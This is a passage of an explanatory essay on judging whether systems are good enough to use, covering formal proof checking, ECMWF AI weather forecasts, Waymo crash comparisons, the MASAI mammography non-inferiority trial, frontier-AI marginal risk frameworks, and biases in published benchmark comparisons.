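A checker can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3:\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

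This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would lead someone to recheck it. A mistake that makes the statement true but much easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally restricted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to odd numbers. Then $a^n + b^n$ is even and $c^n$ is odd, so they can never be equal. Lean would accept this two-line argument, and a careless reader might believe it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem. The sorting routine that always returns an empty list likewise satisfies a specification that is weaker than the intended one.

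How much people have to read depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. People had already written its formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), and experts had examined it carefully before the AI proof existed. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, is much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof, but the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He considers the proof itself the best evidence for the definitions, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable.

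Readers also have to check that a formal proof covers the claim they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily be misled.

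### How far guarantees can reach

These methods guarantee rather narrow things, but some researchers want to guarantee that an advanced AI system will not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a bound on the probability of a violation.

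Supporters, who don't claim that anyone can model the whole world, argue that the model needs only enough detail for the property in question and can err on the side of caution. Suppose a robot arm needs half a second to stop, and its engineers assume that people approach at no more than 2 metres per second. They can then prove that the arm won't hit anyone while moving if it starts to brake whenever someone comes within 1 metre of its reach. The proof relies on a limit on people's speed and doesn't require predicting what anyone will do.

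The main objection is that such a proof applies only to the model. If someone runs at 4 metres per second, the arm may hit them even though the proof is valid. Suppose a verifier shows that, under the model, the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and further work on the proof won't improve it.

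Existing benchmarks show how easily a proof can end up covering a model of the world instead of the world itself. In the verification competition, one set of tasks concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone. The drone's motion comes from a network trained to imitate the real physics, so a proof of stability applies to the imitation. Another set concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, which a second network generates. A third set concerns sentences, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. The verifier checks a region around several rewordings of each sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside that region.

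Supporters can reply that a verifier may use a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of just one. This helps when the right model is among them, but not when everyone has overlooked the same thing, which is van Fraassen's worry that we may be choosing the best of a bad lot.

A guarantee also needs a specification precise enough to check. "The arm never touches a person" meets that requirement once engineers have defined the sensors and distances, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is too vague because harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it.

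Supporters of formal guarantees argue, with good reason, that testing can't establish that a rare disaster will never happen. A million trials without an accident are still compatible with a risk of about three in a million per trial. The achievements of 2026 also weaken the old complaint that formal proofs take too much labour. AI can now write millions of lines of proof, and it can help build the tools. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition, by having Claude write its code over two months. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model more accurate.

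*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests the more modest approach of extracting part of what a network has learned and turning it into ordinary code that people can verify. Its example is a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise her mother's face, a task that, like reading handwritten digits, has no specification.

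The case for guarantees is therefore strongest for software, computer chips and machines in controlled surroundings, where engineers can state the requirement and measure how far the model may be wrong. It is weakest for systems that talk to people or act freely among them. Engineers can still guarantee particular properties of these systems, such as that they can't make a payment without a valid signature, but the quality of their advice has to be judged by comparison with an alternative.

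## Deciding whether better is good enough to use

After an evaluator shows that a system beats an alternative, someone still has to decide whether people may use the system. They must choose which alternative to compare it with, how far it may fall short of that alternative, and what to do if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Weather services, road regulators, medical researchers and AI companies answer these questions differently.

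### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs two systems side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the equations of physics. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network that learned from records of past weather. ECMWF put the network's single forecast into daily operation in February 2025 and its ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes, in July.

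ECMWF reports that both versions beat their physical counterparts on most measures of weather at the surface and higher in the atmosphere. It says that a second version of the single forecast, introduced in 2026, also predicts waves and snow cover better than the physical model.

The network had larger errors than the physical model in mountainous areas when ECMWF (2026) compared five-day temperature forecasts for one winter with readings from weather stations. Other ECMWF slides show the ensemble predicting snow that does not fall. According to these slides, the network captures extreme events but underestimates or misjudges the size of some types.

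Many users care most about extreme weather, and two recent studies favour AI models for forecasting it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistical correction to single forecasts from three AI models and from ECMWF's physical model, then scored the results with extra weight on extremes. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI ensembles also beat the physical ensemble on record-breaking heat, contrary to earlier claims. However, the ranking of the models changed with the dataset the researchers treated as the truth.

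Forecasters don't have to settle these questions before using the network, because they can score a five-day forecast five days later. The network runs four times a day, so each location provides about 1,460 forecasts a year, although successive forecasts are too similar to count as independent. A forecaster in the Alps can keep using the physical model, and everyone can return to it if an upgrade makes the network worse. In its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), ECMWF says it wants to combine the two approaches, not replace physical modelling. It could not easily drop the physical model, which helps produce the weather estimates that the network is trained on and starts each forecast from.

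### The average driver and the careful driver

A robotaxi's mistakes are harder to undo. Whether it is "safer than a human driver" also depends on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 11 crashes per million. The average is two. A self-driving car that has 1.5 crashes per million miles is 25% safer than the average but 50% more dangerous than a careful driver. It adds half a crash for every million miles it takes over from careful drivers and prevents 9.5 crashes for every million it takes over from the others.

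British law uses the careful driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer with them than without them. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of these principles, recounts how the country's Law Commissions had considered three standards:

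- as safe as a competent and careful driver;
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average driver.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The June 2026 draft principles set the minimum at the standard of a careful and competent driver. Some people had told the government that this was too low for machines that never tire or drink. Industry replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027.

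The government also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to give statistically significant results, local crash records are not always reliable, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Careful drivers are also a difficult baseline. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, points out that nobody can calculate their crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

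The draft therefore lists behaviours that examiners can test in advance, such as keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A standard that began as a comparison is now closer to a partial specification. The British government assumes that vehicles that behave this way will also crash less, and it will have to check this against each year's crash data.

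### Why 275 million miles

In 2016 the research organisation RAND published a calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety on the road. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a rate of $F$ deaths per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}.$$

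With $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, this chance falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over about 275 million miles, and would have only a 1 in 20 chance of causing none. If a fleet drives that far without a death, the result therefore shows with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

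That is the shortest possible test, because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before putting cars on sale. In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one safety researcher objects that their calculation uses only the miles driven. Engineers already have some confidence in a car from its design and earlier tests, and the researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Counting the earlier evidence can shorten the test, but only to the extent that the evidence is trustworthy.

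### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas:

| Crashes that involved | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
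| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It counts its crashes regardless of fault.

The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

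An independent comparison also favours Waymo, though by less. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government until a rule change in June 2025, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

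IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crash rates by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own study found a 90% lower rate of injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different crashes and years, but the baseline probably explains part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the average human rate for the whole urban area. Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, which raises it if they mostly drive in the denser, more dangerous parts.

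*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects the main criticisms. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Waymo's cars are empty for about half of their miles in California, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, and empty seats can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

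Koopman's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, even though a bad update could make the next version much more dangerous. In December 2025 the company issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Koopman would restart the count after each major update, but a new version would then have too few miles to show anything about serious crashes. Waymo says it tests each major update in simulation and on the road before release.

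The record also shows little about deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about one death per 80 million. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Koopman has put the distance needed at about two billion miles, and at one billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

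The record also doesn't cover snow, which is rare in all five areas, or other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most rivals don't publish theirs. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for judging the industry's safety claims.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. They may well be safer than sober, rested and attentive drivers too. If removing every drunk, tired or distracted driver halved the human injury rate, that rate would still be nearly three times Waymo's. Cheap and pleasant rides could lead people to travel more, but at these rates robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injuries rose. Waymo says the comparison does not establish whether its cars are "safe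 enough". For that it relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable.

### Not much worse than the old treatment

Medical researchers often test a treatment because it is cheaper, gentler or less work than the current one, even though they don't expect it to be more effective. They aim to show non-inferiority, meaning the new treatment is not less effective than the old one by more than a margin they fixed in advance.

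Suppose two radiologists read every mammogram in a screening programme, and cancers they missed later appear in 2.0 of every 1,000 women. The programme wants to save radiologists' time with a new method. Its managers decide beforehand that they could accept a rate up to 20% higher, or 2.4 per 1,000. A trial then estimates the new rate divided by the old one:

| 95% interval for new rate ÷ old rate | Conclusion |
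|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Non-inferior, and also better |
| 0.85 to 1.15 | Non-inferior |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | Non-inferior, but worse |
| 0.75 to 1.30 | Non-inferiority not shown |

For non-inferiority, only the top of the interval matters, and it must lie below 1.20. In the last row, the interval includes 1, so the trial found no significant difference, but the new method could still miss 30% more cancers. A very small trial would almost always produce a result like this, so "no significant difference" is not enough. The third row is uncomfortable but logically sound, because the managers had already decided that a 15% increase was acceptable in exchange for the time saved. Whether it is acceptable can't be determined statistically.

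### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used this design to test AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice.

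In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The trial therefore tested AI working with radiologists, not AI reading alone.

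The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This rate is a better test than the number of cancers found, because screening can find more cancers by detecting ones that would never have needed treatment.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. These rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers, and a rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.66 to 1.19 for the ratio between them. The result would therefore meet a non-inferiority margin of 20% but not one of 10%. It also doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although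 several headlines said AI had cut them by 12%.

Other results make a real benefit more likely. Screening with AI found about 80% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. epocrates reports that this difference was significant and that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results from the trial, cited in Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*, showed 29% more cancers detected with 44% less reading work. A Swedish clinic that is short of radiologists has good reason to adopt the system. A clinic with another AI product, or one where a single radiologist already reads every mammogram, would be making a different comparison.

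### Drift through successive products

A non-inferiority margin allows a small loss, and these losses can accumulate over successive products, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose a second product proves non-inferior to the first, replaces it, and becomes the standard for testing the third. If each product is really 10% worse than the one before, a rate of 1.76 missed cancers per 1,000 women rises to 1.94, then 2.13, and reaches 2.83 after five replacements. That is 61% higher than at the start, even though each product was within a 20% margin of the one it replaced.

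Biocreep isn't inevitable, because new products are often better than old ones. A product that is really 10% worse would also pass a 20% margin less than 10% of the time in a trial the size of MASAI. But if many companies run trials, some of the worse products will pass by luck. Larger trials make a product that is 10% worse more likely to pass, because their confidence intervals are narrower and so more likely to fall within the margin.

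The best protection is to keep comparing new products with the original standard. This gets harder once clinics have stopped using it, since few would go back to double reading to provide a control group. Researchers can instead base the margin on how much the original treatment improved on no treatment, and allow successive products together to lose only a small part of that benefit.

### Marginal risk

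Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Many of them consider the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. Absolute risk is the total, including the risk that would exist without the model.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models as of October 2025:

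- OpenAI's framework said it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.
- Anthropic's allowed it to lower its safeguards in a similar case, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
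- Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model".
- Amazon's looked for material help beyond what other public research or tools, such as internet search, could provide.
- Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's also mentioned other available models.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own association, also uses a comparison. The threshold in its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concerns models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources".

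The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sounds more absolute, since it requires companies to ensure that systemic risks from a model "are acceptable" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). But Williams and colleagues think the code lets companies compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how to protect their own from theft. They find it unclear whether companies may also use competitors' models as a baseline for other safety measures.

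### Measuring the added risk

A model can outscore experts on biology questions without helping a beginner in a laboratory, where much depends on practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group, and independent judges assessed the work. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks.

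This is close to a direct measurement of marginal risk, with the internet as the baseline. But it does not establish non-inferiority, which here would mean "not much more dangerous". With about 76 people in each group, and a task that half of them could do without AI, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. A much smaller increase could matter if many people tried the task. The result also applies only to novices and mid-2025 models. A company with a stronger model would need a new trial, and laboratory trials take far longer than the tests companies usually run before a release.

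### For and against marginal risk

The argument for using marginal risk is that a company can prevent only the risk its own model adds. Suppose existing tools already create a 2% chance per year of some kind of attack, and a new model would raise it to 2.1%. Withholding the model prevents the added 0.1 percentage points but leaves the original 2%, and everyone loses the model's benefits. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Researchers can run a trial with and without a model, but they have little evidence for estimating the total chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

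The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model increases the existing risk by 5%, 15 releases double it, from 2% to more than 4%, even though every company could truthfully say that its own step was small. Biocreep works the same way, except that frontier models arrive every few months. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this effect when developers compare new models with existing ones instead of with a world without modern AI, and finds that they often don't make clear which comparison they are making.

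The added risk from releasing one more model may be larger than it looks. Williams and colleagues point out that releasing a second dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. This argument doesn't apply to accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, releasing a second one like it harms more people because it adds users. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, adds that there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a 10% chance of catastrophe, that share is 1% to 3%, which isn't negligible.

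Williams and colleagues compare the companies' reasoning with that of five asbestos mines that employed the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines would have caused his cancer, so each mine can say he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked there. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

Despite these objections, a company deciding whether to release a model still needs to know its marginal risk. But the objections show that nobody can control the total risk by judging each release separately, so someone other than the companies, most likely a government, has to monitor it.

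### When to use a relative rule

A relative rule permits a system if it is better than an alternative, or not much worse. An absolute threshold permits it only if its risk is below a fixed limit, whatever the alternatives. Four conditions help to decide between them:

| | How soon errors show | What people can undo | Who bears the errors | Is the present alternative acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
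| Weather forecasts | Within days | They can return to the physical model | People who rely on forecasts | Yes |
| Robotaxis | Months for injuries, years for death rates | They can stop the fleet but not reverse an injury | Passengers, and others on the road | Doubtful: tens of thousands die on US roads each year |
| AI in breast screening | Up to two years | They can restore the second reader but not an earlier diagnosis | The women screened | Yes |
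| Frontier AI models | Possibly only after a disaster | They can't recall a model that others have downloaded | Anyone, including people who never use AI | Disputed |

A relative rule is easier to justify when feedback is fast and decisions are easy to reverse, because people can correct a mistaken comparison before it does much harm. If errors appear late or are permanent, people may not learn of a mistake until it has caused a disaster, which is a reason to set a limit in advance.

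It also matters whether the people who bear the errors agreed to the risk. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the argument that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi didn't choose to take part in a trial. Average safety can also improve while one group faces more risk, so the British draft tells developers to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

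If the present alternative is acceptable, a new system usually only needs to be no worse. If it isn't, the decision depends on whether the new system replaces the old risk or adds to it. A robotaxi mostly replaces a human driver, so a lower crash rate means fewer injuries, and more people would die while we waited for a perfect car. A new AI model doesn't remove earlier models, so its risk adds to theirs, and a total that is already too high doesn't justify adding more.

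Regulators can also combine the two kinds of rule, for example by permitting a robotaxi only if it beats careful drivers and stays below a fixed rate of serious injuries. For frontier AI, where nobody can yet estimate the total risk well enough to enforce a limit, they can at least keep the baseline fixed. Frontier Model Forum describes standards fixed at a particular date as an alternative to marginal risk. A company that compared each new model with what people could do in 2023, as well as with its competitors' latest models, would see how small increases in risk add up.

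## How the standard shapes published results

People deciding whether a system is better than an alternative rely partly on published comparisons. Most of these come from researchers testing their own method against other people's, who will find it hard to publish if their method loses.

### Races and experiments

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compared most experiments on search algorithms to track meets. A researcher thinks of a new algorithm, tests it against known ones on standard problems, and publishes if it wins or writes it off as a failure if it doesn't. Hooker called this competitive testing. It shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because each algorithm contains every clever device its designer could think of and so differs from the others in many ways at once.

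Hooker preferred what he called scientific testing, which changes one thing at a time to test an explanation. His example was satisfiability, the family of logic problems that includes 3-SAT. Many algorithms pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, and simplify the remaining conditions each time. Hooker and a colleague wanted to know why some rules for picking the variable work better than others. Perhaps good rules lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, or perhaps they simplify the problem more. They built mathematical models of both explanations and tested the rules in plain programs. The experiments refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second. But the study contributed nothing by the usual standard, because its programs were slower than the best published ones.

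Hooker also thought races bias the choice of problems and algorithms. Test problems usually enter the standard collection through a paper about an algorithm that solves them well. A later algorithm with different strengths does badly on that collection, and its inventor is less likely to publish it.

He concluded that competitive testing is suitable for developing products but not for research. Hutchinson and colleagues think this goes too far, because engineering research has goals of its own. An engineer who needs a faster solver can use the winner of a fair comparison without knowing why it won, but someone who wants to improve that solver, or use it on a different kind of problem, needs to know which of its parts made it faster.

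### Sixty-eight winners out of 69

Research on SMOTE, a method from 2002, shows what can happen when researchers are expected to show that every new method beats the alternatives. SMOTE is meant to stop a classifier from ignoring a rare class, such as fraud among card payments. It adds artificial examples of that class to the training data, each at a random point on the line between two similar real examples. Researchers have since proposed many variants. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audited 71 experimental studies, 69 of which proposed a new method. In 68 of the 69, the researchers reported that their own method was best overall. The exception was also the only study whose researchers had registered their plan in advance.

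A 2019 benchmark by Kovács suggests that even if each new method beat all the earlier ones, most of the gains were tiny. He ran 85 such methods on 104 datasets under the same conditions and scored them by how well the resulting classifier ranked rare cases above common ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Depending on the learning method, the best variant beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009.

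The audit found several practices that make it easier for a new method to beat its alternatives. In 49% of the studies, the researchers chose their method's settings by looking at results on the evaluation data. One team chose from 294 configurations of its own method but only two of SMOTE. Baselines with no artificial examples also became less common, falling from 86% of studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021. Only one study in the audit compared its method with simply giving the rare class more weight.

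The most popular score, the G-mean, also favours these methods. It multiplies the share of rare cases caught by the share of common cases cleared, then takes the square root. Suppose a fraud detector catches 50% of frauds and clears 98% of honest payments, for a G-mean of 0.70. If its owner lowers its threshold for raising an alarm, it might catch 80% and clear 85%, which raises the G-mean to 0.82 even though the detector is no better at telling fraud from honest payments. SMOTE has much the same effect. Across 636 combinations of dataset and learning method, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE scored higher than no resampling 83.5% of the time by G-mean, but only 49.7% of the time by the ranking score that Kovács used.

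Even when a new method really does outperform an older one, readers may learn little from the result. SMOTE, a method for generating synthetic training examples, involves six design choices, such as which real examples to start from. Variants published up to 2009 changed an average of 1.7 of these choices, and those published since 2018 changed an average of 3.6, so a comparison with plain SMOTE can't show which change helped.

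Intharah and colleagues picked influential studies by hand and used AI agents to extract the data, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole literature. In a random sample of other SMOTE papers, fewer researchers used test scores to choose settings, but fewer tested for statistical significance.

### How rarely papers report uncertainty

Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading conferences, 100 on language from 2017 to 2021 and 100 on images from 2019 to 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 31 (16%) reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 (13%) gave error bars of any kind, including variation between runs. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, reported significance. Phrases like "significantly better" were still fairly common.

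Newer counts are mixed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that compared systems using an AI judge. About 46% of these papers reported some kind of uncertainty, but only 20% stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation.

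Many of the reported gains are also small compared with the noise. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, studied 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed others, but at most 13% tested for statistical significance. In the image classification papers, the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical gain meant classifying five more images correctly. Confirming a gain of that size would take a test set at least eight times as large.

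Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that the top method in each paper was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers, and above 30% for 58% of them. For papers on outlining organs or tumours, the shares were lower, at 53% and 25%. The researchers lacked the papers' raw results, so they used other datasets to judge how often two methods are right on the same images. Their conclusion held when they varied this assumption.

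The AI-judged comparisons also depend on the order of the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that judges picked a system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median gain in 53 published win rates was 7.0 points, so order alone could produce a typical result. Only 16% of the 227 papers controlled for order.

### What "state of the art" implies

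On a benchmark, the state of the art is the best result reported so far. The phrase appears in more than 30% of abstracts at many major AI conferences, according to Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*. Oh argues that readers take it to mean more than the best average score. They may also expect the lead to be meaningful, to hold on most tasks, and not to depend on a few of them. He tested these three expectations on ten public leaderboards. For a benchmark with $k$ tasks, let $\delta_i$ be the leading model's advantage on task $i$. A comparison passes if

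- the average of the $\delta_i$ is more than 0.2 times their standard deviation (effect size);
- $\delta_i$ is above zero on more than 60% of the tasks (consistency);
- reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks (robustness).

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. Its average lead is 1.2 points, about 0.24 standard deviations of the per-task differences. Without its best task, A would trail by 1 point on average. A paper could truthfully report that A has the highest average, but a user whose task resembles one of the other four would do better with B.

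Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or all 14 on the two for forecasting. Six of the ten show the range:

| Leaderboard | Lead of first over second | Pairs that fail at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 0.08% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 1.41% | 44% |
| VBench (video generation) | 1.45% | 54% |
| TabArena (yes-or-no predictions from tables) | 0.09% | 61% |
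| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, absolute error) | 0.74% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared error) | 1.32% | 75% |

Across all ten leaderboards, about 52% of pairs failed at least one test. The two forecasting rows use the same models and data, but squaring the errors lets a few badly predicted datasets dominate the average. On MMLU, the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

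A failed test doesn't mean the leader is worse. A company whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks should care about the average, and Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models. But he objects to calling a model superior without saying that it is superior only on average.

### The best of ten equal variants

Reporting only the best of many versions also inflates the winner's score, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a company builds ten variants of a model that are all equally good, and measures each with a standard error of one point. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 points above its true level. The chance that all ten do so is

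$$0.933^{10} \approx 0.50,$$

so half the time the best of them scores at least 1.5 points too high. On average the best score is 1.54 points above the truth. With two variants the average excess is 0.56 points, and with 50 it is 2.25.

Suppose a rival's model is really one point better, and the rival tests it once with the same standard error. The company's best variant will still score higher about two times in three. If the company retested that variant on new items, its score would on average fall back to its true level.

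If the variants differ in true performance, choosing the highest-scoring one also finds a better model. Suppose true performance and measurement error each have a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten variants then scores about 2.2 points above the average, with about half of that lead coming from better performance and the rest from measurement error.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

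This kind of selection was central to a 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks models by visitors' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many variants under anonymous labels and could then choose to publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

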